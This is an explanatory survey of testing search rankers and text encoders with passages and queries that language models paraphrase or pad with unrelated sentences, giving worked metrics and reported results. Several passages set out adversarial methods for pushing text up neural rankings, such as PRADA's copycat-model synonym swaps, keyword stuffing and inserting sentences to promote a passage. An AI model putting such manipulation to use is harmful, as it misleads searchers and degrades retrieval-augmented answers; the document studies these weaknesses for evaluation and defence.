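# Testing search and ranking systems with text that language models have paraphrased or altered

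## How search systems rank text and what a perturbation test measures

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with finding useful text in large collections, as search engines do. A user enters a query, which may be a full question or a couple of words, and the system returns passages (short texts, often a paragraph each) ordered by how well they seem to answer it. Neural networks now do much of that ordering, and nobody can tell from their millions of parameters why one passage ranked above another. Researchers therefore test these systems by making a controlled change to a text, called a perturbation, running the ranking again, and checking whether the passage moved as it should have. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of the altered texts.

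### One query through the pipeline

Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, mention the query "tablespoon in cup", from a set of about a million questions that they drew from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The answer is 16. To find a passage with that answer among millions, a system needs a fast first stage, and the classic cheap one is BM25, a word-matching formula with roots in the 1980s. For every word of the query, BM25 adds this amount to a passage's score:

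w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / M))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, and M is the average passage length in the collection. The weight w is larger for rare words, and k and b are constants, typically 1.2 and 0.75. A second "tablespoon" therefore adds less to the score than the first, and long passages score slightly lower than short ones with the same number of occurrences. The formula ignores word order and meaning, so a passage that gives the answer as "16 tbsp" gets no credit for "tablespoon".

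An embedding retriever avoids this problem. It uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors, so "tbsp" has a fair chance of matching.

Either way the result is a list of candidates, perhaps a thousand. A slower model, called a reranker, then reads each candidate together with the query and reorders the list. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, describe this two-stage arrangement as common in real systems. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, still used it. They merged the top 1,000 passages from each of two retrievers, one that matches weighted words and one that compares vectors,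 then reordered the result with a reranker based on the language model Qwen3-32B and kept 100. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes an answer from such passages, so a ranking error can affect the answer.

To evaluate a ranking, someone has to grade the passages for relevance. In the TREC evaluations, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, assessors have usually given each passage a label from 0 to 3. A 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A 2 means it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in unrelated text. A 1 means it seems related but doesn't answer the query, and a 0 means it has nothing to do with the query.

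An LLM judge is a large language model that assigns such labels from similar instructions in its prompt. Upadhyay and colleagues found that human labels and the combined labels of several models produced much the same ranking of whole systems, but the results varied considerably more on individual queries. This is a problem for perturbation tests, which usually focus on one altered passage under one query.

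Much of the research uses MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. Its editors marked the passages they used to write each answer, but they did not have to mark every passage that could have answered the query. The TREC Deep Learning track reused the collection and graded passages far more thoroughly for a small set of queries. There were 43 of these queries in 2019, and Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) report 54 for 2020 in *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track*.

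### The measures, worked on five passages

Suppose a system returns the five invented passages below for the query "tablespoon in cup", and nothing else in the collection is relevant. The last two columns are for a perturbation test described later.

| Passage | Label | Rank | Label ÷ log₂(rank + 1) | Rank after alteration | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A US cup holds 16 tablespoons." | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | not altered | – |
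| B: a list of kitchen measures with no conversions | 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| C: a long baking guide with the figure 16 near its end | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |
| D: advice on washing coffee mugs | 0 | 4 | 0.00 | 2 | 2 |
| E: a shop page for measuring spoons that mentions the conversion in passing | 2 | 5 | 0.77 | 4 | 1 |

Rank is a passage's position in the list, with 1 at the top. Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first k places. It requires judging each passage as either relevant or not. For passages, Craswell and colleagues count labels 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not, so A, C and E are relevant. Two of them are in the top three, so recall at 3 is 2/3, or about 0.67.

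Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) uses the full grades and gives more credit for relevant results near the top. Dividing each label by log₂(rank + 1) and adding up the column gives 5.40. The best possible order, with labels 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, would give 5.69, so the nDCG at 5 is 5.40 / 5.69, or 0.95. On the human labels of TREC 2025, the organisers' plain BM25 run reached an nDCG of 0.35 over the first 30 places, their merged retrievers 0.60 and their reranked list 0.65.

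If someone pastes the query into D, the passage about mugs, D moves from fourth place to second. This pushes C out of the top three, so recall at 3 halves to 0.33, while nDCG falls only to 0.90. Both figures assume that D's relevance grade should still be 0 after the change.

Two more measures come from work on adversarial text, which is text that someone writes or chooses to make a system err. Attack success rate is the share of altered texts that meet a stated criterion, and mean rank boost is the average number of places gained. Suppose a tester alters passages B, C, D and E one at a time, leaving the other four passages unchanged each time, and the altered passages rise by 1, 0, 2 and 1 places. If the criterion is any rise in rank, three of the four meet it, so the success rate is 75%. The mean rank boost is 1.0.

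*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions, under which a rise of one place is a success. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) counts a success only when the altered passage reaches first place or, in a looser version, the top five. Under the first-place rule, the same four alterations have a success rate of 25%, so a success rate means little unless its criterion is also reported.

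The two measures can also disagree. Karmakar and colleagues attacked monoT5, a widely used reranker, on the 2019 queries in two ways. Swapping several words for synonyms succeeded 69.8% of the time, with an average gain of 11.6 places. Inserting one well-placed word succeeded only 65.2% of the time, but with a slightly larger average gain of 11.8 places. Starting position also matters, since a passage in second place can rise only one place. They found passages between about rank 40 and rank 80 the easiest to move.

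### What the ranking should have done

A perturbation test needs a claim about the correct response before it starts, and the claim differs with the kind of alteration.

A paraphrase rewords a text but keeps its meaning, so a ranker should give both versions the same score. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) builds diagnostic tests from triples, each with a query and two texts. A triple counts as +1 if the first text outscores the second by more than a threshold, −1 if the second outscores the first by more than the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The test result is the average over all triples, which ranges from −1 to +1. *ABNIRML* sets the threshold separately for each ranker, at the median score gap between neighbouring results in its top ten, to ignore differences too small to be likely to change the order.

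They left paraphrase out because each text is a paraphrase of the other, so there is no basis for putting one first. A machine-written paraphrase has a definite original to put first, but the signed average still misleads because large rises and large falls cancel. This happened in another of their tests, where they replaced relevant passages with the bare query and scored them with a ranker called EPIC. The average was only +0.08, even though 98% of the 2,501 scores moved by more than the threshold, with 1,321 rising and 1,129 falling. For paraphrases, the figure to report is the share of scores that move by more than the threshold in either direction.

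The score should not rise when the alteration adds an unrelated sentence, or adds the query to a passage that does not answer it. It is less clear whether the score should fall. Label 2 already covers an answer buried in extraneous material, so a passage with that label may keep it after one more unrelated sentence. Graders' rules for irrelevant text also differ. In TREC 2025, human graders used a scale from 0 to 4 based on how many parts of a long query a passage covered, and the overview's example of a 2 ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. The LLM judges, however, were prompted to take off one grade for irrelevant extra text, which would lower the same passage to a 1.

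Query insertion may change a passage's relevance grade. With "tablespoon in cup" pasted in, the passage about mugs arguably "seems related" to the query, which is the wording for a grade of 1. Ranking it above other passages graded 0 is therefore not clearly an error, but ranking it above C or E is. MacAvaney and colleagues also point out that some searchers want text that repeats their words, for instance when they are looking for one particular page.

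A distractor is a passage that resembles an answer but does not contain the correct one. It should score below a true answer, but its score can still be high, and it may correctly rank second. The tester needs to know the correct answer to apply this test. One way to make a distractor is to swap a detail. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, describes tests in the ABNIRML family that replace one entity with another of the same type, such as New York with Moscow.

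The same change to passage A, with "US" removed, might produce "A cup holds 12.5 tablespoons." That is correct in Australia, where a tablespoon is 20 millilitres and a cup is 250, so a test that treats the altered passage as wrong will fail a ranker for correctly putting it first for a cook in Sydney. Incomplete labels cause the same problem on a larger scale. Bajaj and colleagues warn that MS MARCO probably contains passages that answer a query but that no editor marked, so a tester who treats every unmarked passage as a non-answer will sometimes be wrong, and the failure rate alone can't separate the tester's mistakes from the ranker's.

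### From keyword stuffing to language models

People altered text to raise its search ranking long before anyone did it for research. Early web spammers stuffed pages with the words they expected users to search for, or stitched together sentences from other sites. Stuffing works under the BM25 formula because each extra match adds to a page's score, though by less each time.

ABNIRML used altered text to diagnose how rankers behave. Shuffling the words of a passage cannot change its BM25 score, but it lowered the scores of rerankers that used BERT and T5, two early neural language models (averages of −0.38 and −0.72 on the scale from −1 to +1). This is reassuring, since scrambled text is worse text. MacAvaney and colleagues also added a sentence from a non-relevant passage to the end of relevant ones. BM25 scores tended to fall (−0.18), but BERT and T5 scores tended to rise (+0.13 and +0.27),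 even though these newer rankers were better at finding relevant text.

*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on neural rankers that tries to raise a text's rank by replacing a few of its words with synonyms, without access to the target ranker's internals. The attack first sends queries to the target ranker and trains a copycat model on the rankings it returns. It then uses the copycat's gradients, which measure how much each word influences the score, to choose which words to change. Finally, it tries synonyms one word at a time and keeps a swap only if the target ranker moves the text up.

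On MS MARCO passages, 91.4% of the texts altered with synonyms rose in the ranking, compared with 99.5% of those that simply repeated query words. The argument for synonyms was that people would not notice the changes, and Wu and colleagues had three people check this on longer web documents. The judges rated grammar on a five-point scale, giving the original documents 3.50, the synonym versions 3.23 and the repetitive ones 1.69. At its strictest setting, a spam detector flagged over 99% of the repetitive documents and under 20% of the others.

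Meaning held up less well in the synonym versions. Judges could give 2 for full agreement with the original and 1 for partial agreement, and their scores averaged 1.37, although an automatic similarity score was about 95%. In the paper's example, "Enhanced bibliography for this entry" became "Heightened bibliography to that entries".

Language models were attractive for altering text mainly because they can write whole fluent sentences. In 2020, MacAvaney and colleagues wanted a function that would reliably raise or lower a text's fluency, but judged this too difficult with the techniques of the day. They instead used an existing dataset in which four fluent speakers had corrected each sentence. Fluency also helps attackers avoid detection. Tamber and Lin note that passages from gradient methods often read unnaturally, which makes them easier to catch. They recount that by 2023, Chen and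 colleagues were using a language model to write sentences that work the query into the text to be promoted. However, some rankers score a language model's style differently from human writing with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias.

Testers also use generated text because it takes less work than human writing and can be produced in larger quantities. TREC 2025 needed long queries of several sentences, and none were readily available. Upadhyay and colleagues found it cumbersome to have people write them, so they generated them automatically from clusters of shorter queries. A dataset of human corrections also limits a tester to the texts people have corrected, about 5,000 pairs in the ABNIRML fluency test, whereas a model can rewrite any passage for any query. A model can also write the passage to be altered. For some of their attacks, Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write a perfectly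 relevant passage and inserted the unrelated text into that, instead of looking for an existing passage.

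## Paraphrasing passages and queries while keeping their meaning

Getting a paraphrase that keeps the meaning is the hard part of a paraphrase test, and it starts with the instruction to the model.

### The instruction and the random draw

The paraphrasing instruction is often little more than a sentence. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used a prompt that begins "Rephrase the following text while keeping its original meaning" and then limits the model to one answer without commentary. For texts in other languages, they added an instruction to answer in the language of the input. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) uses almost the same prompt and reports a total cost of $10.22 for its paraphrases.

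A prompt this short requires only that the meaning stay the same, so the model chooses the wording, order, length and tone. A longer prompt can limit those choices. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) used one to make questions harder to read without changing what they asked. The model had to stay within 10% of the original length, keep technical terms, leave abbreviations unexpanded, add no information, and keep a question as a question. It could change common words and sentence structure.

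Models given the same paraphrasing prompt can change a passage in different ways. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes several rewrites of a 96-word text about Meat Loaf's album *Bat Out of Hell*. The original gives the release date (September 1977), the record label, the sales (over 43 million), a place in a *Rolling Stone* list and four musical influences. Given a short prompt to rewrite the paragraph in its own style with the same information, ChatGPT kept all of those facts but added that the album "quickly became a sensation" and that the magazine "recognized its greatness". LLaMA, Meta's model, added no praise but dropped the detail that this was the singer's first collaboration with the composer Jim Steinman. It also wrote a muddled sentence that ranked the album's musical style, rather than the album,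 343rd in the list.

Both versions of this passage would fail the rules that Jang and colleagues wrote for questions. ChatGPT's version adds new claims and runs to 108 words, while LLaMA's has only 83. These faults don't matter for the query "when did bat out of hell get released", since both versions include the date. But LLaMA's version is a worse answer for someone looking for Meat Loaf's first record with Steinman.

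A model may change the information in a passage even when the prompt tells it not to. Chen and colleagues asked for a version of a 96-word passage that was at least 300 words long and left the information unchanged, and the model filled the extra space with compliments and two song titles. The longer passage partly answers a query about the songs on the album, which the original did not, so any existing relevance label for that query is out of date.

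One prompt can also produce many paraphrases of the same text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score z and draws one at random, with probability proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. For example, if the candidates after "A US cup" are "holds" at 60%, "contains" at 30% and "is" at 10% when T is 1, the chances become 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature gives more varied paraphrases but raises the risk of an odd word that shifts the meaning. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of draws. With the same software and settings, the same seed normally reproduces the same paraphrase, and a new seed gives a new one.

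### How PTEB chooses its models

PTEB (Paraphrasing Text Embedding Benchmark) tests encoders, the networks that turn texts into vectors for an embedding retriever. Most of its data isn't search data. Nine of its English datasets consist of pairs of texts, mostly single sentences, that people rated for similarity, and the benchmark treats these ratings as the correct or "gold" scores. The encoder's similarity score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors. Its result on a dataset is the rank correlation between its scores and the human ratings, which is 100 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

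Frank and Afli tested three open models both as judges of paraphrases and as paraphrasers. To choose the judge, they had each model rate the sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Gemma-3-27B's ratings agreed best with the gold scores, although all three models were less accurate on longer texts. To choose the paraphraser, they had each model rephrase the sentences, then compared how similar Gemma rated the results to the originals, how many words had changed, and how long the rephrasing took.

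| Model | Agreement with people, as judge | Similarity of its paraphrases (0–5) | Edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.2 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.0 | 4.44 | 0.55 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 4.39 | 0.63 | 5.35 |

Edit distance is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. It measures only wording, not meaning. Changing "A US cup holds 16 tablespoons" to "Sixteen tablespoons fill one US cup" scores 1.0, the maximum. Changing it to "A US cup holds 14 tablespoons" scores 0.17, though only this second change makes the sentence false.

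The researchers chose Gemma, which was the fastest of the three models and changed the most words, but whose paraphrases had the lowest similarity to the originals. Because Gemma had rated its own paraphrases, the researchers had three other models rate them too, and the average ratings ranged from 4.22 to 4.68.

During evaluation, Gemma writes new paraphrases of the test texts, the encoder turns them into vectors, and the benchmark compares the vectors' similarities with the original gold scores. Frank and Afli repeated this with six seeds. The spread between seeds was usually well under one point, though it reached 2.2 points for one encoder on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentences.

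### What the encoders lost

Averaged over the nine datasets, every encoder scored lower on the paraphrases.

| Encoder | Original | Paraphrased | Change | Change on STS12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 84.90 | 79.87 | −5.03 | −14.20 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84.43 | 79.34 | −5.09 | −11.16 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 81.45 | 78.75 | −2.70 | −7.60 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.35 | 75.39 | −4.96 | −10.79 |
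| embeddinggemma-300m | 69.31 | 67.62 | −1.69 | −8.58 |

Scores fell by 3.90 points on average. Without STS12, where the average fall was 10.47, the figure would be about 3.1. At the other extreme, scores on STS22 rose by 0.53. Its texts average 461 words, and Frank and Afli suggest that a changed word matters less in a long text than in a ten-word sentence.

The encoder whose score fell least, embeddinggemma-300m, was the weakest both before and after paraphrasing, so a small drop doesn't mean an encoder is good. The ranking of the five encoders on the nine-dataset average didn't change, so someone using the benchmark only to pick the best one would have made the same choice either way.

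Larger encoders were no more robust to rewriting. Frank and Afli compared three sizes of the Qwen3 encoder. The version with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points, the 4-billion version 5.5 and the 8-billion version 5.0, though the larger two still had higher absolute scores. Frank and Afli's follow-up, *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), adds other kinds of rewriting, such as summaries and translations. In its separate comparison of model sizes, which covered 14 encoders from three families, the gap between scores on original and rewritten texts stayed near five points at most sizes.

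PTEB provides much less evidence on retrieval, with only two search datasets. ArguAna uses whole arguments as queries, and TwitterHjerne uses questions from Danish Twitter users. The average nDCG over the first ten places fell by 1.30 points on ArguAna and 0.40 on TwitterHjerne. On ArguAna, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.75 points for two encoders to a gain of 3.40 for embeddinggemma-300m, so gains and losses partly cancel in the average. MacAvaney and colleagues had the same problem with signed averages.

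Frank and Afli paraphrased only the queries in these datasets because the passage collections were too large to paraphrase. At Gemma's speed of 0.27 seconds per text, paraphrasing the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO once would take about 27 days on their computer, and doing so for six seeds would take five and a half months. A tester can instead paraphrase just the top-ranked passages for each query, but then a few machine-written passages compete with many human-written ones, and the difference in style may affect the ranking.

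### Brittle encoders or altered meaning

A lower score on paraphrases may mean that the encoder relies too much on particular words, or that the paraphrases changed how similar the two sentences are, so the gold score no longer fits. For example, suppose the invented pair "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a flute" has a gold score of 2. If the paraphraser turns both into "A man is playing an instrument", an encoder that gives them the highest possible similarity is correct but is penalized for not matching the old gold score.

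Frank and Afli relied on model judges for PTEB's English paraphrases and did not systematically check them by hand. They paid people to rate paraphrases in eight other languages. Those ratings averaged 4.05 out of 5, but French averaged only 3.78, and 13% of the Hausa pairs got a zero.

For HTEB, Frank and Afli tested the gold scores much more directly by asking people to rate English sentence pairs before and after paraphrasing. On a scale from 0 to 5, the mean rating hardly moved, from 2.36 to 2.28. Individual ratings shifted by 0.65 points on average, and 88% stayed within one point. Some of that shift is because people don't always give the same pair the same rating twice. But the average shift was only 0.45 when the pairs were translated into another language, so inconsistent rating probably doesn't explain all of it. Shifts of this size would reorder many neighbouring pairs, so even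 a perfect encoder would lose some points against the old scores.

There is also evidence that the encoders are at fault. The HTEB study compared how far one encoder's vector moved for each rewritten text with people's ratings of how well the rewrite kept the meaning. For most kinds of rewriting the correlation was only about −0.2, so the vectors often moved a long way even when people thought the rewrite was faithful. The PTEB results also suggest a problem with the encoders. All five were tested on paraphrases from the same seeds, so outdated gold scores should lower each encoder's score by a roughly similar share, but on STS12 qwen3-embedding-8b lost 17% of its score and e5-mistral-7b-instruct lost 10%.

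Both causes are probably at work, which would make 3.90 points an overestimate of how brittle these encoders are. The figure also comes from a single paraphraser, Gemma. Frank and Afli found that three other wordings of the prompt changed one encoder's average score by less than a point. Changing the paraphraser mattered more. In a trial on one dataset, models that changed more words tended to cause larger drops in score. Frank and Afli chose Gemma partly because it changed so many words, which made their test harsher than it would have been with gpt-oss-20b.

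### Fresh wording against memorised tests

Another reason Frank and Afli paraphrased at evaluation time was to avoid contamination. Public test data tends to end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has seen the test. A fixed set of paraphrases would eventually leak too. PTEB generates new ones for every run, so no encoder can have trained on their exact wording.

Paraphrasing protects only partly against models that have memorised the test. Frank and Afli themselves mention a 2023 study in which Yang and colleagues showed that training on rephrased test questions could raise a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on a benchmark. If training on one wording helps with another, a model that has memorised the original test will keep some of its unfair advantage on the paraphrases. PTEB also leaves the passages in its search datasets in their original wording.

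Testers also check for contamination by paraphrasing a benchmark and seeing whether scores fall. *Test of Time* (2025) calls this method widely used and notes that earlier studies consistently found falls. A fall by itself could mean memorisation, but the two explanations given earlier are also possible.

*SPENCE* (2026) has a better design because it compares benchmarks of different ages. It tests models that turn English questions into database commands, and it orders the paraphrases of each question by their distance from the original. Accuracy fell with distance on three older benchmarks, but showed little or no such trend on a newer one, BIRD. If the paraphrases were losing the meaning of the questions, accuracy should have fallen on BIRD too. Memorisation of the older benchmarks is therefore a more likely explanation, although the benchmarks may differ in other ways.

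HTEB has a similar comparison for encoders. Frank and Afli had Gemma translate one of the English datasets into German, so that the same sentence pairs appeared in wording the encoders are unlikely to have seen. Rewriting lowered multilingual encoders' scores by 7.7 points in English and 6.1 in German. The gap is consistent with the encoders benefiting slightly from familiar English wording. But Gemma had also written the German sentences, so the gap may instead exist because its rewrites changed them less.

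### Rewording a query

Queries are harder to paraphrase safely than passages because they are short, and a small change can alter what the searcher is asking for (the information need). The relevance labels were made for the original query, so they may not apply to the altered one.

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) give an example of a paraphrase without seeming to notice that it changes the query's apparent meaning. The original query, "why does king from tekken wear a mask", is about a fighter named King in the video game series Tekken. The paraphrase, "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask", sounds like a question about whoever rules Tekken. They produced their paraphrases with older tools, either by translating text into another language and back or by using a small model trained to paraphrase.

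Researchers tested eight embedding retrievers, old and new. Paraphrasing cut nDCG@10 by 13 to 20% on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but only by about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average 17.6. The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to query length, since a long query has other words the retriever can use. On MS MARCO, replacing a single word with a synonym lowered scores more than paraphrasing did, by 22 to 27%.

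On MS MARCO, a typo lowered the score of the oldest retriever, Contriever, by about 42%, but lowered the scores of three newer ones by only 6 to 12%. With paraphrases, the gap between older and newer retrievers was much narrower. This would be expected if some paraphrased queries had a different meaning from the originals, because a better retriever can't correct for that.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, used GPT-4o to rewrite about 1,500 queries each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches) and 378 from BioASQ, a biomedical set. For each query, GPT-4o wrote five versions in a more formal tone, five with redundant information, and five that were deliberately ambiguous. A separate program added typos. The team tested the altered queries on all twelve combinations of four retrievers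 and three language models that wrote the answers.

The table has two of the retrievers, BGE (which compares vectors) and BM25 on passage text. The figures are recall at 5, in percent.

| Queries | Retriever | Original | Formal | Redundant | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
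| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 |

Only the formal versions are strictly paraphrases. For example, "When does the cannes film festival take place" became "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?", which has the same meaning. Such changes lowered BGE's score by one to three points. BM25's score fell by three to seven points, as expected, because BM25 matches words.

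In the redundant version, the Cannes query grew into a long sentence about filmmakers, actors and the picturesque city in France. The sentence still contains the question, but BM25 also scores passages on the extra words, and on BioASQ it lost 20 of its 45 points. The ambiguous versions are the most doubtful paraphrases. Perçin and colleagues told GPT-4o to make it unclear how to answer the query, for instance by changing "rapper" to "artist". Passages about painters are then a reasonable result, but they score zero against the labels for the original query. BGE's 13-point fall on Natural Questions is therefore poor evidence that it is brittle.

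They also looked at where wrong answers came from. On Natural Questions, changes in the final answers correlated most closely with changes in retrieval. On BioASQ with redundant queries, one combination of BGE and a Llama model showed a correlation of only 0.05 with retrieval, but 0.35 with the Llama model's performance when it was given the correct passages directly. So a rewording can leave the ranking almost intact and still cause errors when the model generates its answer.

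Perçin and colleagues used an encoder to measure the similarity between old and new queries, to check that the meaning had survived. Jang and colleagues told their model to keep the encoder similarity of the harder-to-read versions above 0.7. Such checks are somewhat circular, because encoders are sensitive to wording even when the meaning stays the same. A strict cut-off would throw out faithful paraphrases that encoders handle badly, which are the ones a tester most wants to keep.

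Jang and colleagues had both machine and human rewrites to compare in their study of systems that decide for themselves whether to search before answering. GPT-5-mini rewrote 500 questions from each of six datasets in several ways, and twelve volunteers, mostly researchers in or near the field, rewrote 100 from each dataset. Two of the paper's authors checked 100 of the machine rewrites; one accepted 96% and the other 98%.

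One setup was tested on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The system answered 59.2% correctly with the original wording, 59.0% when the model had turned the questions into statements, 57.2% with the harder-to-read versions from the constrained prompt, and 55.2% with slangy versions. Accuracy fell to 43.4% with the human rewrites, slightly lower than with spelling errors. With BM25 as the retriever, the human rewrites lowered accuracy much less, from 61.0% to 57.1%.

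The human rewrites were shorter than the machine ones and harder for a language model to predict, so tests that use only machine paraphrases are probably too easy. But people can also change a question's meaning when they rewrite it. One original question asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier, and the volunteer's version asks who was born first. The correct answer is now the director instead of the film, but a system that gives it may get no credit because answers are scored against the film's title.

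Language models can also put too much knowledge into the queries they write. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short descriptions of why someone is searching and asked for the query that person would type. One description concerned a friend worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model wrote a query with "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the searcher would probably learn only from the results.

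Across 77,004 queries, an automatic check flagged 7.4% of the specific concepts as knowledge of this kind, with flagged concepts appearing in 97 of the 100 topics. Human reviewers agreed with about two thirds of the flags, so the true share may be nearer 5%. Explicitly telling the model to avoid unsupported concepts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Ma and colleagues had more success generating many queries and then selecting among them, which eliminated 99% of the flagged concepts.

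## Inserting unrelated sentences into relevant passages

Inserting an unrelated sentence leaves the original text intact, including the answer, whereas rewording can lose the passage's meaning. The harder problem is deciding how a passage should rank when it answers the query but also contains irrelevant text.

### Making and rescoring the altered passage

The tester takes a query and a passage that answers it, then finds or writes a sentence on another subject. The tester inserts this sentence at the start, middle or end of the passage and runs the ranker again on the same query. For example, the query could be "tablespoon in cup" and the passage could be Passage A from the earlier example, "A US cup holds 16 tablespoons." The invented sentence "Steam trams once frightened the horses that pulled the city's older carriages" shares no words with the query, and adding it lengthens the passage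 from 6 words to 18.

BM25 gives the longer passage a lower score, an adjustment called length normalisation. The passage still contains "cup" and "tablespoon" once each (assuming the system ignores plural endings, as many do), so f stays at 1 and only the length L changes. Tamber and Lin give the average length of an MS MARCO passage as 58 words. With k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, each matching word originally added this amount to the score:

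w × 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 6 / 58)) = 1.58w

With 18 instead of 6, it adds 1.39w, 12% less. In a passage of average length, the same sentence would reduce it by about 8%. The sentence's position makes no difference because the formula only counts words.

An unrelated sentence can contain a query word by chance. "The home side won the cup after extra time" is unrelated to kitchens, but inserting it into the passage makes "cup" occur twice. "Cup" then adds 1.74w to the score and "tablespoon" adds 1.44w, where w is the word's weight. If the two words have equal weights, the passage's score is almost the same as before the insertion. A tester who draws sentences at random should check for such overlaps.

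Neural rankers react very differently to sentences that are irrelevant but close to the topic. In the ABNIRML tests, some added sentences tended to raise BERT and T5 scores, but Tamber and Lin point out that these sentences came from search results for the same query, so they were still somewhat related to it.

Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, tested the two kinds of text separately. They took BM25's top 100 passages for each of the 43 TREC 2019 queries and added text from other passages. When text added at the end came from passages labelled 0 or 1 for the same query, monoT5 moved the altered passage up by 8.5 places on average. When text added at the end came from passages judged for other queries, monoT5 moved the altered passage down by 1.9. BM25 moved passages up by 0.9 places in the first case and down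 by 18 in the second. The rises in ABNIRML are therefore weak evidence about sentences that are truly unrelated.

### Eleven models and one stray sentence

Tamber and Lin inserted sentences drawn at random from MS MARCO, with no intended connection to the query. They kept only sentences with 30 to 300 characters, at least five words, a verb and a noun. They used five random sentences for each of the 97 queries from TREC 2019 and 2020, so every figure in the table below is based on 485 altered passages. For the middle position, they put the sentence between two randomly chosen neighbouring words, so it often split another sentence.

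The experiments covered five embedding models (two sizes of BGE, E5 with and without supervised training, and Arctic) and four rerankers (MiniLM, two sizes of monoT5, and RankT5). Each ranker's host passage for a query was the one it scored highest. The embedding models then ranked the altered copy against the whole collection, and the rerankers ranked it against BM25's top 100. The two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, labelled the altered passages from 0 to 3.

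Each cell gives the percentage that met a strict criterion (first place, or a label of 3), followed by the percentage that met a looser one (the top five, or a label of at least 2).

| Model | One at start | One in middle | One at end | Two at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 2.5 / 34.2 | 4.3 / 48.9 | 6.8 / 59.6 | 0.8 / 16.1 |
| BGE-large | 8.7 / 56.3 | 9.1 / 68.9 | 10.7 / 76.3 | 3.5 / 34.6 |
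| E5, supervised | 9.9 / 66.4 | 12.4 / 73.6 | 23.1 / 83.7 | 3.1 / 39.2 |
| E5, unsupervised | 3.5 / 33.2 | 13.2 / 59.4 | 15.9 / 53.8 | 2.7 / 21.9 |
| Arctic | 8.9 / 56.1 | 12.2 / 77.7 | 14.0 / 83.9 | 2.5 / 32.2 |
| MiniLM | 0.4 / 62.5 | 4.9 / 84.1 | 6.8 / 92.6 | 0.2 / 42.9 |
| monoT5-base | 0.4 / 57.3 | 4.7 / 84.7 | 16.7 / 96.9 | 0.4 / 34.8 |
| monoT5-large | 0.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 77.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 | 0.0 / 29.1 |
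| RankT5 | 7.2 / 74.4 | 4.9 / 85.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 | 3.1 / 55.9 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 53.2 / 97.9 | 31.7 / 94.6 | 30.6 / 96.1 | 55.7 / 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (judge) | 22.6 / 59.5 | 25.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 59.8 | 13.2 / 61.6 |

Tamber and Lin imagine someone adding an altered copy of a ranker's top result to the collection, with the original still there. The copy can rank first only by outscoring the original, which is clearly an error because the copy has the same answer plus unrelated text. With one inserted sentence, the copy ranked first more than 15% of the time in only three of the 27 combinations of ranker and insertion position.

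The top-five figures look far more alarming but are much weaker evidence of ranker error. A copy of the best passage with one stray sentence added probably belongs just below the original, or below a few other passages with clean answers. A ranker that sensibly put the copy second every time would still give the attack a 100% success rate under the top-five criterion. Second place is a success for someone trying to get an advertisement seen, but it doesn't mean the ranker made a mistake.

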